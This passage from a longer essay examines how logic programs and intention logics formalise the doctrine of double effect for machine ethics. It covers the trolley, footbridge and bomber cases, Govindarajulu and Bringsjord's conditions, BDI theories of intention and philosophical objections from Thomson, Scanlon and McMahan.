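| F1, F2, F3a and F3b | met | met |
| F4 | met, after 0.49 seconds | not met, after 0.055 seconds |
| Verdict | permitted | forbidden |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together, bringing the total to a little over four seconds. Larger cases may be harder. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that even ordinary first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question about what follows from what. This is a particular problem for F1 and F3b, which require that no proof exists, because a program that hasn't found a proof may not have searched for long enough.

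The switch and footbridge cases differ only at F4. Pushing the man passes F3b because the only intention the program derives is that the two people should live. No rule derives from this an intention to kill the man, or even to push him, although Foot held that people intend their means. The intention operator therefore does not help distinguish the two cases.

It also creates a problem for the doctrine of triple effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe as allowing a harm that serves as a means, provided the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. In their program, this would mean dropping F4 and keeping the rest. But then the program would permit the push, which Kamm's doctrine forbids.

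### Removing the people involved in a harm

F4 needs a test for means. Suppose a bad fact holds at one time and a good fact at a later time. The program deletes every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in the bad fact. If the good fact then no longer holds, the bad fact was a means to it. (The printed definition keeps those formulas and deletes the others, but this seems to be a slip, since the explanation and the examples describe the opposite.)

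On the footbridge, the bad fact is the third person's death, so the program deletes everything about him. Nothing then stops the trolley, and it kills the other two. In the switch case, the other two survive whether or not he is in the description, so his death is a side effect. The test is attractive because the programmer only has to describe the situation and doesn't need extra rules about what serves as a means to what.

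But removing a person removes everything he does as well as what happens to him. In a case that is not in the paper, a rescuer jumps onto the runaway trolley, pulls the brake and breaks his wrist. The trolley would have stopped even if he had not been hurt, so the injury is a side effect. To test this, the program deletes every formula about the rescuer, including the one in which he pulls the brake. Without the brake, the trolley kills the two people. The program therefore classifies the broken wrist as a means to saving them, and F4 forbids the rescue. A counterfactual test that removed only the injury would avoid this error, because the rescuer would still pull the brake.

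The same thing happens when one person receives both the harm and the benefit. If a drug makes a patient sick for a day and cures her within a week, the program tests whether the sickness is a means to the cure by removing the patient. Without her there is no cure, so the program counts the sickness as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when both facts involve the same object, such as a window that someone hits and breaks. They consider it good enough for a first attempt because it handles the trolley cases. But many medicines have side effects in the patient they help, and the program would count any that came before the benefit as a means.

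The donor case remains unsolved too. Removing the man on the side track also removes the patient's new heart, so F4 forbids throwing the switch. If F4 applied only to the good effects that F3a identifies as intended, it would permit throwing the switch.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a way to apply their conditions to an existing planning program, provided it exposes its intentions and prohibitions. A planner's intentions are its goals, and they suggest a different definition of means for planners. An effect is a means to a later one if some action in the plan has the first effect as a precondition and a subsequent action produces the second. This definition would work badly on the footbridge case, where the plan may consist of a single push. There would then be no subsequent action, so the man's death could not count as a means.

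### The owner of the knife

Why not add belief and intention to an ordinary logic program? Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that the programs of Berreby and colleagues and of Pereira and Saptawijaya are extensional. In an extensional system, two names for the same thing are always interchangeable. That is harmless when the subject is a man's weight, but it goes wrong with mental attitudes. Suppose a detective knows that whoever owns the knife is the killer, and the owner is Moe. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the following happens:

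1. The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. The detective does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe is the owner of the knife.
4. From 1 and 3, the detective knows that Moe is the killer.

The last line contradicts the second, even though all three premises could be true. The same mistake can occur with intentions. In Saptawijaya and Pereira's example, an agent pushes a cart onto the loop without knowing that a man is inside. If the cart is John's hiding place, the substitution would imply that the agent intends to push John's hiding place onto the track.

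Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this with a theorem prover called ShadowProver. Before passing a problem to an ordinary prover, it replaces each statement about an attitude with a single symbol, so the ordinary prover has no access to the names inside the statement and cannot swap them.

A logic programmer can fairly reply that step 4 depends on replacing equals with equals, which an ordinary logic program doesn't do unless someone adds rules for equality. It treats `moe` and `owner(knife)` as different terms that stand for different things. The programmer would express ownership as a relation, `owns(moe, knife)`, and the program would need a rule to conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The simpler version of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own test for means assumes that everything has just one name, although they also give a version without that assumption.

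They also concede, to the logic programmer's benefit, that all the rules of a logic like theirs can be encoded accurately in first-order logic. They object that the resulting programs can be "excruciatingly slow", so the dispute is at least partly about speed and convenience. Still, the reply shows only that a logic program can avoid the false conclusion. If the program can't express that Moe and the owner of the knife are the same person, it can't represent the detective finding this out either. This limitation doesn't matter in the standard trolley cases, where both kinds of program permit the switch and forbid the push.

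### Two bombers and the side-effect problem

The deontic cognitive event calculus has no rule for deriving new intentions from those an agent already has. A fuller theory needs one, because people who intend an end are normally committed to intending the means as well. The rule must not treat side effects as intended, however. The philosopher Michael Bratman examined the difference between means and side effects in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, using two bombers. The terror bomber plans to kill the children in a school so that the enemy will surrender. The strategic bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to the school and is just as sure as the terror bomber that the children will die, because he knows the explosion will kill them.

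Bratman distinguished the terror bomber from the strategic bomber by what each goes on to think and do. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He will reject any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, and if the children survive the first raid, he will be inclined to try again. The strategic bomber has no such problem, and an evacuation wouldn't interfere with his plan. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) surveys the formal work that grew out of Bratman's theory. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and on Bratman's view intention is a commitment that doesn't reduce to the other two.

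BDI logics usually represent attitudes with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs, and intends whatever is true in every world compatible with its intentions. It seems natural to add that the second set of worlds should lie within the first, since agents make plans for the world as they take it to be. But Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, show that this makes agents intend too much. Applied to the strategic bomber, the reasoning runs:

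1. He bombs the factory in every world compatible with his intentions.
2. In every world compatible with his beliefs, if he bombs the factory, the children die.
3. Every world compatible with his intentions is also compatible with his beliefs.
4. So the children die in every world compatible with his intentions, which means that he intends their deaths.

This is the side-effect problem. A program that used such a logic to check F3b would forbid both the strategic bombing and throwing the switch, because it would reject any action with a foreseen harm, including those that double effect is meant to permit.

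The third premise is the obvious one to reject, but without it the logic fails to imply some intentions that a rational agent must have. Beddor and Goldstein give the example of Carol, who intends to get drunk and believes that she must first buy alcohol and that she will have a hangover. If she is rational, she intends to buy the alcohol, but she need not intend the hangover. The logic implies that she intends both if it includes the premise, and doesn't imply that she intends either if the premise is dropped.

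### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out to show how agents can avoid intending every side effect they foresee. They built intention out of other notions in stages, which Meyer and colleagues simplify as follows:

1. An agent has an *achievement goal* if she believes that something is not yet true and prefers that it become true.
2. The goal is *persistent* if she keeps it until she believes that she has achieved it or that it is impossible.
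3. She *intends* it if it is a persistent goal and she believes she can achieve it by an action of her own.

Cohen and Levesque keep the premise that caused the trouble, which is that the worlds an agent prefers all lie within those she believes possible. The strategic bomber therefore "prefers" that the children die, but only in the sense that they die in every world he is choosing among. If he learns before the raid that the school will be empty, he will prefer worlds in which the factory is destroyed and the children live. He will then have given up the goal of their deaths without achieving it or thinking it impossible, so the goal was never persistent and he never intended their deaths. The terror bomber would have kept the goal and looked for another way to kill the children.

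Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution works only if the agent at some point stops expecting the side effect. A strategic bomber who expects the deaths until they happen keeps them as a goal until then, so he counts as intending them. On this definition, two strategic bombers could take off in the same state of mind but with different intentions, because only one of them will later hear of an evacuation.

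Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, repaired some other faults in Cohen and Levesque's theory. One was that the theory ruled out intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row, since an agent can't have a goal of having done what she believes she has just done. In the revised theory, an action is intentional only as a way of bringing about some outcome, so a lumberjack's second chop is intentional because it aims at a deeper cut than the first. They grant that a trace of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision.

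### Loosening the tie to belief

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as basic instead of defining it. They model possible worlds as trees whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Each world the agent believes possible must contain a narrower one that fits her goals, which must in turn contain a still narrower one that fits her intentions. But a world that fits her intentions need not match any world she believes possible.

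In their example, a woman believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. The worlds that fit her intentions can include one in which she has the tooth filled and feels no pain. Pain is then not present in all of those worlds, so she doesn't intend it, however firmly and permanently she believes it will come. She can still use this belief in planning, for instance by taking a painkiller with her.

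The same freedom extends to means, which is a problem. Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent can intend one thing and believe that it will always bring about a second without intending the second. Their proof doesn't require the second to be a side effect. In their logic, the terror bomber can believe that the war can't end unless the children die, and still intend to end the war without intending their deaths. A program that used this logic for F3b would acquit the strategic bomber, but it could condemn the terror bomber only if its input stated that he intended to kill.

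Some unwanted intentions also remain, because agents in this logic intend everything that follows logically from what they intend. Beddor and Goldstein give the example of police who intend to arrest whoever committed a murder. It follows logically that there was a murder, but the police surely don't intend that there was one.

*Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* presents the choice between Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's as a trade-off. Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something you believe you won't do, but not to intend something you merely aren't sure you will do. Cohen and Levesque's logic models some aspects of this thesis faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. Rao and Georgeff's solves those problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis.

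Meyer and colleagues report another solution, by Su and colleagues, which replaces the usual sets of worlds with a more flexible structure. Its drawback is that someone who prefers two things together need not prefer each of them. For example, a bomber could prefer that the factory be destroyed and the children live, without preferring that the children live.

### Intentions as answers to a practical question

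Beddor and Goldstein keep the premise that intentions lie within beliefs and add a second requirement. They hold that people form intentions in answer to the question of what to do, and they represent this question by a decision problem, a list of mutually exclusive options that the agent is deliberating about. An agent intends something if and only if:

1. It is true in every world compatible with her intentions.
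2. It amounts to choosing one of her options, or to choosing some group of them without settling on one.

Carol is deciding whether to buy alcohol and whether to drink, which gives her four options. "Carol drinks" covers exactly two of them, and so does "Carol buys alcohol". "Carol has a hangover" doesn't match any group of options, because the options don't specify whether she has one. She therefore intends to buy alcohol and to drink but doesn't intend to have a hangover, even though she has one in every world compatible with her intentions.

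This works only if the decision problem includes the means, so Beddor and Goldstein add a causal constraint. If an agent is considering something and believes that it requires a certain means, her decision problem must cover that means too. They argue that means and side effects should be treated differently because attention is limited. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to succeed in getting drunk, whereas thinking about the hangover doesn't. For the same reason, the terror bomber's decision problem must include the children's deaths, while the strategic bomber's need not.

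The account runs into trouble when an agent thinks ahead. Beddor and Goldstein describe a "reflective carouser" who considers the hangover, hesitates, and drinks anyway. If her options are the most detailed courses of action she has thought about, one of them is to buy, drink and have a hangover, so the account implies that she intends the hangover. This would be a serious defect in a program for double effect, because the proportion condition requires an agent to consider the harm it will do. A strategic bomber would intend the children's deaths if he had agonised over them, but not if he had never thought about them.

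Beddor and Goldstein suggest removing from the decision problem anything the agent doesn't believe will help to satisfy her desires, all things considered. This removes the hangover but keeps the buying and drinking. It seems right, but it means the logic no longer explains the difference between means and side effects. That difference now comes from the agent's beliefs about what causes what, and a program would still need a way to work out which effects contribute to the goal. They acknowledge that how to fill in the decision problem depends on one's philosophical view of the distinction, and they offer this only as one attractive way to do so.

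### Statements that are true in the same worlds

Another difficulty arises when an action and its side effect always go together. In that case the derivation is even shorter:

1. The strategic bomber intends to bomb the factory.
2. In every world under consideration, he bombs the factory if and only if the children die.
3. The two statements are therefore true in the same worlds and match the same options.
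4. So he intends that the children die.

Beddor and Goldstein leave open which worlds to consider, but one of their suggestions is to use those compatible with the agent's beliefs. On that suggestion, even the unreflective Carol intends the hangover as well as the drinking if she is certain that she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks, because "has a hangover" then covers the same options as "drinks".

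Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a logic of intention must block this inference too. In one example, a citizen's monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies, so she knows that her taxes are paid if and only if her paid taxes go on ceremonies. She can still intend to pay her taxes without intending to fund the ceremonies. In another, a railway clerk looks through 48 tickets for the one with the service number a customer has asked for. The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00 but intends only to hand over the right number. Khaitovich and Özgün also show that a more refined version of Beddor and Goldstein's theory, which compares the subject matter of statements, still fails to separate simple statements that are true in the same worlds.

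Their own logic is *hyperintensional*, meaning it can treat two statements differently even if they are true in exactly the same worlds. Each decision problem is now a basic item with no internal structure and is no longer built out of worlds. The model separately records which statements would at least partly solve it. An agent intends something if it is true in every world compatible with her intentions and at least partly solves the problem she is working on. "The factory is destroyed" can then solve the strategic bomber's problem while "the children die" does not, even if neither ever happens without the other.

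The proof that the unwanted inference fails uses a model with only one world, in which two statements, p and q, are both true. Statement p solves problem a, statement q solves problem b, and both also help to solve the combination of a and b. An agent working on problem a alone intends p but not q.

The logic still has some useful rules. An agent who intends two things intends their combination, and no agent intends both a thing and its opposite. If one thing necessarily brings another, an agent who intends the first also intends the second, provided the second helps to solve her problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms yield exactly the statements that are valid in models of this kind.

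The drawback of this flexibility is that the logic doesn't require the terror bomber's problem to cover the deaths he needs, because it has no operator for belief and no counterpart to Beddor and Goldstein's causal constraint. Whoever builds the model has to specify that the deaths help to solve his problem but not the strategic bomber's. This is uncomfortably similar to the ACORDA programs, in which the programmer labelled a killing `i_kill` or `ni_kill`.

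Khaitovich and Özgün draw the line where they do because they hold that people intend only what they believe they control. The citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal treatment of control for later, and it isn't clear that control would help with the bombers, since the strategic bomber can save the children by staying on the ground, just as Carol can avoid a hangover by staying sober. Beddor and Goldstein accept that Carol controls whether she gets a hangover, and they explain why she doesn't intend it by what she is deliberating about.

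Once the decision problem is filled in, either account would let F3b detect intentions that tests of cause and effect miss. The bystander who hates the man on the side track is deliberating about how to kill him, so the man's death is part of the bystander's decision problem and the bystander intends it. F3b would then forbid him to throw the switch, and the five would die if nobody else could reach it in time.

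## Whether permissibility should depend on intention

Thomson (1991) argued in *Self-Defense* that an agent's intention does not affect whether an action is permissible. If the only bystander who can divert a trolley away from five people hates the man on the side track, it seems perverse to let the five die because of his hatred. If Thomson is right, the bystander may throw the switch whatever he intends, and a program for machine ethics does not need an intention condition.

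### Looking inward

Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Under double effect, we would have to say yes if he would be aiming at the factory and no if he would be aiming at the children. She could not believe that he should decide by "looking inward for the intention" with which he would drop the bombs. The factory, the hospital and the likely deaths are the same whichever he aims at.

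In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he takes to be poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought it was surely permissible for him to give it to her, since she needs it to live. He is gravely at fault for trying to kill her, but on Thomson's view people can be at fault for doing something permissible, and can also do wrong without being at fault.

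T. M. Scanlon makes a similar argument in the first of the two papers in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). We use moral principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. Scanlon thinks intention matters mainly to the criticism. Suppose a man asks why he shouldn't break a promise that has become expensive to keep. The answer is that he promised. It would be odd to tell him that he would be acting for money, although we might say so later when explaining what was wrong with his reasoning.

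Scanlon then needs another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong. He points out that the rules of war allow deadly force only for a military objective, and demoralising a country by killing civilians is not one. A raid might destroy a factory and also demoralise the public by killing people nearby. On his view, such a raid is permissible only if it would be permissible without the demoralising effect.

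He treats rescues the same way. A driver could easily restart a stalled car carrying medicine to a dying patient, but five other people need the patient's organs. The driver must still help, because the benefits others would get from the patient's death do not create an exception to the duty to save him. If they did, our bodies would be resources on which everyone had an equal claim.

Scanlon does not claim to have shown that intention never matters. If you tell a friend your troubles and he listens only to collect material for a comic novel, he may wrong you. But Scanlon thinks the wrong is that he lets you go on talking under a false impression.

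### A rule without intentions

Scanlon does not propose a rule, but a programmer could turn his remark about the raid into one that needs no list of goals. The program would ignore any benefit that other people get only through a harm, then check whether the remaining benefits outweigh the harm. In the footbridge case, the five survive only because the trolley hits the man, so no benefit is left to justify his death. In the donor case, the program ignores the transplant but counts the lives of the five, who would survive even if the man survived too, so the bystander may throw the switch.

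The table compares this rule with a ban on intended harm and a ban on any harm that leads to a benefit. Berreby and colleagues programmed roughly the second ban in 2015. The table assumes, as Foot does, that people intend the means they use.

| Case | Ban on intended harm | Ban on harm that leads to a benefit | Ignore benefits that others get only through the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch to save the five | permitted | permitted | permitted |
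| Throwing the switch out of hatred | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Throwing the switch when the man is a donor | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Diverting the trolley in the loop case | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Amputating a leg to save the patient | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

Scanlon's principle permits the amputation because the person who loses the leg is the one who benefits. He acknowledges that self-defence would need an exception, since disabling an attacker helps the victim only by harming the attacker. The loop case is another problem for him because he agrees with Thomson that the bystander may divert the trolley, and he leaves this problem unsolved.

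Thomson would not accept this rule either. In a footnote, she dismissed any version of double effect that concerns "sheer causal order" instead of intention. Suppose a raid destroys both the factory and the hospital, and the enemy surrenders because of the children rather than the factory. She thought this could hardly show that the pilot was wrong to drop his bombs. This is a good objection to a ban on every harm that leads to a benefit, but it is weaker against the rule that ignores such benefits, which still permits the raid if the loss of the factory was enough to justify it.

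### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, judged that arguments like these had probably made double effect a minority position among moral philosophers, but he defended the relevance of intention to permissibility.

McMahan denies that the pilot has to examine his own intentions. Before settling on a reason for doing something, people who want to act permissibly usually ask whether they may do it. If the pilot has already decided to terrorise the enemy, he can ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no. *A Critique of Scanlon on Double Effect* states the principle as a limit on the intentions that people may form and carry out, which fits this reply.

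The reply also applies well to a planning program. "Bomb the factory to destroy it" and "bomb the factory to kill the children next door" are different plans, even if both begin with dropping the same bomb. A program can reject the second and keep the first without examining its own motives.

Alfred's case is harder to answer. McMahan says that Alfred may not give his wife the drug in order to kill her, but may give it for an acceptable reason. But he admits that Alfred has no acceptable reason while Alfred believes the drug is poison. McMahan therefore distinguishes what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the agent's evidence or beliefs. If nobody were entitled to take the drug from Alfred, McMahan would even encourage him to give it to her, although Alfred would think he was committing murder.

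McMahan says much the same about a commander who must choose a pilot for a justified raid on a military target beside a children's hospital. One pilot has good intentions but would probably miss, while the other is highly competent and hopes to kill the children. He thinks the commander may send the competent one, because preventing other people's bad intentions matters little compared with the success of the mission.

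This concession makes an intention condition harder to justify in a machine. A programmer is in much the same position as the commander, since both arrange for someone or something else to act. If the commander may send the pilot whose intentions are bad, it is unclear why the programmer should make a machine refuse a justified action because of the intention behind it.

Wołk objects that Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), attacks an absolutist version of double effect, according to which permissibility depends solely on intention. Few defenders need a view that strong, but the pilot example also counts against the milder view that a bad intention can rule out an otherwise permissible raid. Moschella complains that critics detach double effect from the wider moral theory it belongs to. That may be fair, but a programmer who installs the principle in a machine also detaches it from that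 theory.

### Equal harms

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a simpler objection. One man dies and five people survive whether the bystander throws the switch or pushes the man off the footbridge, and death is no worse for the man when it is a means to the rescue. A machine that does not push him therefore allows five deaths to avoid one, which consequentialists consider the worse result.

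Thomson and Scanlon do not rely on this argument, since neither thinks that good results can justify every harm. A consequentialist might accept a ban on harmful means as a policy if agents that make exceptions tend to misjudge when to make them. But if a machine could reliably recognise the cases where breaking the ban saves lives, a consequentialist would want it to break the ban in those cases.

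### Using people

Warren Quinn's answer starts from the people who suffer the harm. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes agents who deliberately involve people in something to further a purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved". When this harms those people, he calls it direct agency. The bystander on the footbridge needs the man beside him for the rescue, but nobody needs the man on the side track, and the rescue would go better without him. According to McMahan, Quinn held that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against harm that an agent merely foresees. A large enough benefit can outweigh this protection.

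Thomson doubted that there is anything specially bad about using someone. She described two subway workers with a train coming towards one of them. The endangered man could save himself in three ways:

- He could pull the other man out of an alcove and take his place.
- He could force his way into the alcove and crush him.
- If there were no alcove, he could shove him in front of the train to stop it.

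Only the shove uses the other man, but Thomson saw no difference in how bad the three actions are. Someone who crushes a man to death acts as if the man were not there, which is hardly more respectful than using him.

Each of these actions trades one life for one, though, so the proportion condition would probably forbid them all. Quinn's claim is that it takes a larger benefit to justify direct harm, and a fair test of it needs more lives at stake. The switch and footbridge cases provide that, and most people do judge them differently. (Thomson herself later changed her mind about the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2008 she thought it would be wrong for a bystander to throw it.)

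Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect depends on fine distinctions between intentions, but she does not side with Quinn. In a passage McMahan quotes, she denies that the terror bomber's victims have a right that he act only for the right reason. She thinks that if a tactical bomber may drop the same bombs, the victims cannot point to anything affecting *them* that counts against the act.

McMahan replies with a case about killing and letting die. A man's enemy is about to murder him. You could save the man only by firing a gun that would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. But his organs could save several people, and the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the man in the head first. He seems to have a right that you not kill him, even though he would have died at about the same time anyway. That right cannot be based on any difference in how he fares.

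The example shows that a right can depend on a fact about the agent, in this case who fired the gun. But a program could find that fact in a description of events without knowing why anyone fired. Quinn's argument could likewise support a right not to be made to play a certain role in someone else's rescue, whatever the rescuer's state of mind. Quinn included purpose in his definition, but even without it the victim could make the same complaint, that the rescue depended on harming him.

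### Bans that guide planning

Another defence treats double effect as advice to people with good aims on how they may pursue them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading Aquinas on self-defence this way. A man who sets out to kill his attacker will direct his efforts to that goal and is likely to be more vicious than one who only wants to stay alive.

Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, adds that some bans work only if people settle them in advance, because under pressure we are good at finding reasons to treat the current case as an exception. He cites research on dieters who planned to put any leftovers straight into the freezer. The plan helped them lose weight, but not if it included the reason "because I want to remain slim", which apparently prompted them to reconsider.

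A ban on torture needs the same firmness, and Holton argues that its wording has to involve intention. The wording "cause no pain" would forbid necessary medical care. A list of forbidden techniques would encourage interrogators to invent new ones. The concept of torture includes an intention, and he thinks no description that omits intention picks out the right cases.

A causal rule might come close if it forbade making people suffer for benefits that others get only through the suffering. This would prohibit torture for information and allow a painful operation that helps the patient, but it would also prohibit prison sentences meant to deter others, which work only because prison is unpleasant. Holton's argument is therefore serious for familiar concepts such as torture and murder. But he suspects that intentions matter little to permissibility where no such concept applies, which he thinks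 is true of many of the standard examples from war and euthanasia.

### The case for using the distinction in machines

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that people will expect machines to handle moral dilemmas as humans do and to justify their decisions. They cite experiments in which people's judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, and note its role in many legal systems. In their view, the doctrine "in a sense rises above philosophical debates" about which ethical theory is best.

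Thomson and Scanlon agree with most people that we may not kill someone to use his body. They dispute only whether the killer's intention explains why. A machine could reach most people's verdicts by checking either intentions or causes, so agreement with those verdicts does not favour either method.

The law offers more support for intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that crimes require malicious intent, with criminal negligence as an apparent exception. But *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, which applies Kant's philosophy of law to machines such as self-driving cars, argues that legal duties concern only outward conduct, so someone who avoids theft purely from fear of punishment has still obeyed the law. These claims are compatible, because courts seldom consider why people obeyed the law but often consider what they intended when they broke it. Courts usually do this after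 the event, when Scanlon also thinks intention is relevant.

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* also gives a reason against pushing the man that does not depend on the agent's purpose. Even if the man had an ethical duty to jump, nobody else would be entitled to force him. But the paper describes the legal duty in trolley cases as a duty not to kill someone *intentionally*, so its account still depends partly on intention.

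A program with separate conditions can also report which one an action violates. This helps anyone trying to correct the program, as the smart home that refused to evacuate its residents showed. But programs based on other principles can provide explanations too. A utilitarian program could list the lives saved and lost. The most informative thing a double-effect program could report about the footbridge is that the man's death would stop the trolley, which is a fact about causes. A report that the action passed F3b would mean only that the program had failed to prove a bad intention, which would not reassure anyone who suspected one.

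Berreby and colleagues emphasise a different advantage, the separation of facts from ethical rules. This is a good reason to build programs in layers, but it applies equally to utilitarian rules. The separation also suits causal rules better than rules about intention, because a program can derive causes from its description of events but needs extra information about what the agent is trying to do.

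### Do constraints save computation?

Kowalski gives a computational argument for moral constraints. An agent often lacks the time or knowledge to find the best action by predicting and comparing all the consequences. Even with enough time, people could choose values that served their own interests and harmed everyone else's. He concludes that societies need constraints that are simple enough to apply in a hurry.

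This is why Kowalski's own constraint covers only deaths that an action initiates directly. To find out whether an action *causes* a death, an agent might have to follow a chain of events of any length. Kowalski recognises that even a simple constraint takes time to apply, and suggests that Bob might have time to form his plan to throw John but not to apply the constraint against killing.

This is a good argument for simple prohibitions, but double effect is not very simple. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking whether a plan uses a harm as a means is computationally hard in the worst case. A plan that passes must also satisfy the proportion condition, so the agent still has to estimate the consequences. The agent saves the most computation when a quick check rejects a plan outright.

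Kowalski's agents could make one such check with little computation, by scanning their subgoals for a forbidden harm. This would be a computational argument for a rule about intention, since the subgoals are what the agent is trying to achieve. But John's death is not among Bob's subgoals, so to detect it the agent has to work out what will happen to John, which takes more computation.

### Changing the stated goal

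Restricting the means condition to the agent's goal solves the donor case, but it lets an agent change the verdict by stating a different goal.

Suppose the footbridge is overloaded and might crack. An agent states that its goal is to reduce the load, and pushes the heavy man off. The push would reduce the load even if he survived, so his death is not a means to this goal. His body also stops the trolley, which saves the five as a side effect. If the proportion condition counts every benefit, the program permits the push because it saves five people and kills one.

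Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition F3a closes this loophole by counting only intended benefits. Preventing a crack in a bridge is not worth a man's life, so to satisfy F3a the agent would have to make saving the five one of its goals, and the man's death would then be a means to that goal.

But once the same goals govern both the means condition and the proportion condition, the choice of goal makes little difference to whether an act is permitted. A well-meaning agent can adopt as its goal any benefits that outweigh the harm and do not depend on it, and if there are none, stating another goal will not help. The program may as well look for such benefits directly, without a list of goals. A programmer could draw the same rule from Scanlon's remark about the raid.

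Holton, who thinks intention matters in some cases, agrees that people cannot make an action permissible just by choosing a better intention. A pilot who wants civilians dead does not make his bombing permissible by resolving to aim at the factory instead. People may also be unable to switch intentions at will. McMahan reports Scanlon's view that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. But if a machine's goals are lines in a program, someone can change them by editing a line, so a rule that relies on those lines is easier to get around.

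A change of goal can matter because the goal affects what the agent does next. McMahan gives a variant of the loop case in which the bystander has diverted the trolley and then finds that she has time to free the man. She would obviously have to free him in the plain switch case, but in the loop case she needs his body to stop the trolley, so her plan gives her a reason to leave him there. McMahan sees no important difference between refusing to free him and pushing him off a footbridge.

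A program could forbid that refusal without information about her intention, since the five would benefit only through the man's death. To do so, it would have to check her options again after she threw the switch. If it checked only once, at the start, it would need information about whether her plan depended on the man staying where he was.

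## How the description of a harm changes the verdict

In the footbridge case, the man who is pushed doesn't have to die for the five workmen to be saved. The trolley stops because it hits something heavy, and it would stop even if he survived. His death then looks like a side effect, so the doctrine of double effect seems to permit the push. This is the closeness problem, where someone can describe a harmful means so narrowly that the harm itself no longer counts as the means.

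### The man in the cave and the bomber's victims

Foot illustrated the problem with a party of potholers. A fat man leading them out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind him. He will eventually be rescued, but the others will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. They might argue that they only want "to blow him into small pieces" and merely foresee his death. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for the doctrine of double effect to accept this argument. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already made a similar point about a real operation, in which a surgeon crushes an unborn child's skull to save a woman in labour. Hart observed that the child's death is not strictly a means to saving her.

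Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, turned the difficulty into a general argument. To find out whether a bomber intends civilian deaths, he asks whether the bomber would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that nobody would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs change too:

- If no others change, the terror bomber still expects the enemy to lose heart and the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory. Both go ahead.
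- If every causally connected belief changes, both call off the raid. The tactical bomber knows that he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so he now expects the factory to survive.
- If only beliefs about the effects of the deaths change, the terror bomber calls off his raid and the tactical bomber goes ahead.

Only the third version distinguishes between the two men. The counterfactual programs do essentially the same thing when they set a harm to false, leave earlier events unchanged and derive what follows.

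Bennett then noticed that even this version does not condemn the terror bomber. The bomber only needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" for long enough that the enemy believes they are dead and surrenders. He would still drop the bombs if he thought the civilians would all revive after the war. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a more realistic example, in which the plan works equally well because the civilians hide in deep shelters until the surrender and the enemy never finds out. McMahan adds that hardly any plan strictly requires a death, so on this narrow view of intention double effect would condemn very little.

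Bennett uses the example of a politician to argue that a temporary effect can sometimes be separated from a permanent one in this way. The politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He knows that the union will never re-form, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. It seems right to say that he intends only the month's disruption. Bennett could find no principle that allowed this description of the politician and ruled out the matching description of the bomber.

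A simpler reply, which *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives, is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead *by* making them dead, so their deaths are a means after all. A program could express this as follows:

```
surrender :- seem_dead.
seem_dead :- dead.
dead :- bombed.
```

If the program blocks `dead`, it can no longer derive `surrender`, so the deaths are a means. But the second line could instead read `seem_dead :- bombed.`, since what the enemy sees is the bombing and the ruins. The deaths would then be a side effect, although both versions describe the raid fairly. *Plans and their Accomplishment* grants that the reply to this problem fails in more sophisticated cases. The reply also doesn't help with the footbridge case, because the man's death isn't what stops the trolley.

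### Splitting a fact in the footbridge plan

The plan-based test of Lindner and colleagues forbids pushing the man partly because of how they describe him. Their model has a single variable for the man, with two possible values:

```
push:     requires  man = on_bridge
          makes     man = dead_on_track
advance:  if man = on_bridge, makes men = dead
```

The following variant is not in their paper, but its result follows from their definitions. It records the man's position and his condition separately:

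```
push:     requires  place = on_bridge
          makes     place = on_track, life = dead
advance:  if place = on_bridge, makes men = dead
```

The man's death keeps its utility of −1, his position has a utility of 0, and everything else stays the same. The test deletes one effect of the push at a time and reruns the plan.

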